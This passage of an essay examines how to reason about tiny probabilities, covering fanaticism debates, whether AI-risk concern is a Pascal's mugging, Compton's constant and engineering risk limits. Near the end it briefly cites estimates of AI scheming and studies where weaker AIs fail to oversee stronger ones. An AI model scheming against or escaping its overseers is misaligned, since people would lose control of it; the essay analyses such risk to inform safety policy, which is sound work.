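| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent on its own. Someone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a certain year for practically nothing, and dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

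- A **reckless** theory says that, for any certain good and any tiny probability, some large enough prize would make the gamble better.
- A **timid** theory says that a slight drop in probability is sometimes too high a price for any increase in the prize, however large.
- A **non-transitive** theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

On a theory of the third kind, every trade could be worth making even though the first ticket is better than the last. Few people want to give up transitivity, and Beckstead and Thomas set that option aside.

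Treating small probabilities as zero makes a theory timid only at the threshold. Someone who valued years without limit and used Buffon's threshold would accept 9,205 trades, which would lower their chance to about 1 in 10,000, and then refuse the next one. Neither the acceptances nor the refusal looks sensible.

Bounded utility does better here. Suppose that *y* years of life have a utility of *y*/(*y* + 100), which never reaches 1. Someone with this utility function stops after five trades, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, because multiplying the years by ten again would add less utility than the extra 0.1% risk would take away.

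Limits on value have drawbacks, especially when the prize is other people's lives. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version raises the prize to 10,000 people, but 1% of winning tickets fail and save only 999. That is clearly better. The next version has the same failure rate, but saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and a winning ticket that fails saves nobody. A timid theory, on which no prize is large enough to justify trading a 10% chance for a 9.9% chance, implies that at least one of those improvements made things no better.

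Timid theories also make our choices depend on what happens in places we can't affect. Suppose one option has a good chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, and a second has a chance a trillion times smaller of creating a trillionth as many. The first seems obviously better. But suppose also that a distant galaxy will contain some happy lives in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. The first option would then add lives only to a universe that already has some, while the second makes it slightly more likely that there are any at all. In some cases like this, a timid theory implies that the first option is no better than the second.

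### In defence of long shots

Some philosophers defend recklessness, usually under the name fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other would research computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a minute chance that this donation, and only this one, would let infinitely many happy minds exist. Fanaticism implies that the second donation is better, and that it would still be better if the number of minds were finite but large enough.

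Wilkinson admits this verdict is hard to believe, but he distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. People who can't feel the difference between those figures probably can't feel the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ either. This weakens the objection to fanaticism, but it isn't evidence that fanaticism is right. Untrained intuition also supports many of the premises Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism.

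His positive case for fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse. According to the Global Priorities Institute, one of his arguments is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be inconsistent across high-stakes and low-stakes decisions or be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. Another is that their choices may depend on remote events, so that someone deciding between the two charities might first have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt.

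Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, answers that separability, the principle behind this last complaint, can't be right in general. Separability means that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests it with a lottery W, which creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case (1, 3, 7, ...). So W is better than either X or Y. By separability, getting W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than getting X here and Y there.

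Now we toss an extra coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. W in both places would create the same number, so separability implies that an outcome is better than itself.

Russell thinks we must give up either separability or the assumption that only the number of lives matters. Restricted versions of the principle can still support fanaticism, and he finds every consistent view "very strange", so he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that the argument from ancient Egypt survives Russell's objection.

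According to a forum summary of his paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues against banning long shots but doesn't argue that we must take them. On this view, which he calls permissivism, a reasonable person may leave some gambles unranked. Permissivism fits how uncertain the arguments are, though it gives little guidance to someone deciding where to donate $2,000.

### Is concern about AI a Pascal's mugging?

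Critics sometimes dismiss worries about AI's goals as a Pascal's mugging, in which the size of the threatened loss makes up for the lack of any reason to expect it. If their objection is that a catastrophe is too unlikely, most estimates are far too high to fit this description. Carlsmith's was over 10% by 2022, and the median in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%. Even the "perhaps 0.1% or less" that Belrose and Pope give for scheming could be ten times Buffon's threshold.

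Nor does the worry need astronomical stakes. The table counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (Pascal's credence in the mugger) | 0.0000008 |

A one-in-a-million risk, near the bottom of the forecasting tournament's range, is still comparable to ordinary dangers that governments spend money on. Below about 1 in 8 billion, the argument has to rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and only then does it begin to resemble the mugger's argument.

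The charge of Pascal's mugging is stronger when it concerns one person's chance of preventing the catastrophe. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that 10,000 researchers working together could lower this to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. If they all applied Buffon's threshold, none of them would do the work, just as the asteroid operators would not fire, even though as a group they have a 1 in 100 chance of saving everybody. Each researcher's share is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. The case for doing the work is not a mugging, provided that one percentage point is a fair estimate of the reduction.

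The figures can be very different for a small donor. Wilkinson cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a young child's death for about $3,710, so a gift of $100 saves about 0.027 lives. To do as much good for people alive now, $100 spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. Donors are open to the charge of relying on speculation about the distant future only if they expect a smaller effect than that.

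Some arguments rely on much smaller probabilities. Russell discusses Bostrom's claim that, because so many people could live among the stars, lowering existential risk by about 10⁻²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who chose that reduction in risk over saving the lives would almost certainly be letting 100,000 people die for nothing. Russell thinks the puzzle matters in practice because people can move money from fighting malaria to reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI.

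At that scale it is also unclear whether the effect is good or bad. A donation to AI safety might help researchers prevent a disaster, or it might help a company build dangerous systems sooner. If someone puts these chances at 1.00 and 0.99 in a trillion, the expected benefit depends on the difference, which is 1 in 100 trillion, and nobody can judge either chance that finely. The mugger's offer has the same weakness, since a stranger with magic powers may be just as likely to punish people who pay as to reward them. Someone could answer this objection with evidence that a particular project works, but not with a larger estimate of the future population.

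The charge therefore depends on who is acting as well as on the risk. It is weakest against a government or a large AI company, which might change the total risk by a noticeable amount. Kosonen also argues that discounting small probabilities, as Monton's rule does, doesn't undermine the case for caring about the far future.

### When a possibility is not enough

Sceptics reasonably object that the mere possibility of a goal can't justify an expensive policy. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist, but nobody can work out from this whether to spend a trillion dollars on preventing one.

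To see what probability would be enough, let us value each life at $10 million, which is close to what US government agencies use. The lives of 8 billion people are then worth $8 × 10¹⁶, and a policy costing $1 trillion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least

10¹² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁶) = 1 in 80,000.

If the risk is one in a million, removing it completely would be worth only $80 billion, and the sceptic is right to object. If the risk is 5%, the policy needs to remove only one part in 4,000 of it to justify its cost. Showing only that a dangerous goal is possible doesn't establish which of these cases we are in, and neither does calling the idea far-fetched.

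Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 13,000 to be worth it. The 1% is itself a guess about what AI might do. A critic who demands strong evidence for AI's dangers but treats its possible cures as certain applies a different threshold to each.

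A cheap precaution can be justified even if it reduces the risk by much less. By the same arithmetic, $10 million of extra testing would be justified if it lowered the risk by 1 in 8 billion. This is another reason to doubt that a risk stops mattering below some single probability. The useful limit depends on how much it would cost to reduce the risk and how else the money could be spent.

### From Compton to aeroplanes

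In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Writers often credit Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, with setting the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

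The origin of this limit is doubtful. The best-known technical report, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, contains no such probability. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses would be greater. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem during the war, later insisted that ignition was impossible and that no probability was involved. Compton or Buck may have restated a safety margin as a probability. If the limit was real, it allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives out of the 2.3 billion people then alive.

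Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but confident calculations about bombs could be badly wrong. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Anyone who estimates a probability at three in a million has to allow for mistakes like that.

Engineers in other fields set limits too, each for a definite period and a definite kind of harm.

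| Field | Event | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft | A particular system failure that would destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Serious damage to a reactor's core | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | A large early release of radiation | About 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |

Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft had roughly 100 possible failures of this kind, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours. This method accounts for many small risks adding up, which a rule that ignored each of them would not do.

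The nuclear limit for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, looks loose by comparison. If 400 reactors each ran at exactly that limit, one core would be damaged about every 25 years. But the harm is usually local, and reactors have other barriers to contain it. The same limit would be much harder to justify for a risk of killing everyone.

AI developers and regulators have not agreed on a probability of disaster small enough to ignore. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk they would accept, then use this to limit what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. They advised companies to rely mainly on these limits for now, since testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than the probability of a disaster. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025),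 companies should also decide in advance which risks are acceptable, but the code does not prescribe a probability.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues use "Compton constant" to mean the probability that a race to build very powerful AI ends in a loss of control. They estimated that a weaker AI would successfully oversee a much stronger one about 9% to 52% of the time, depending on which of four games was used. Games are a poor guide to the real probability of losing control, but these failure rates are far above Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. The median researcher's estimate of 10% is about 33,000 times that limit.

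Testing alone could hardly show that an AI system's risk of catastrophe is within the three in a million that Compton is supposed to have allowed. By the rule of three, testers would need about a million independent trials without a failure, and if every copy of a model shares a goal, each trial might have to be a separate training run. Developers would have to rely on an argument that the system is safe. If that argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it is flawed, Ord and colleagues' formula gives a total risk of at least one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.
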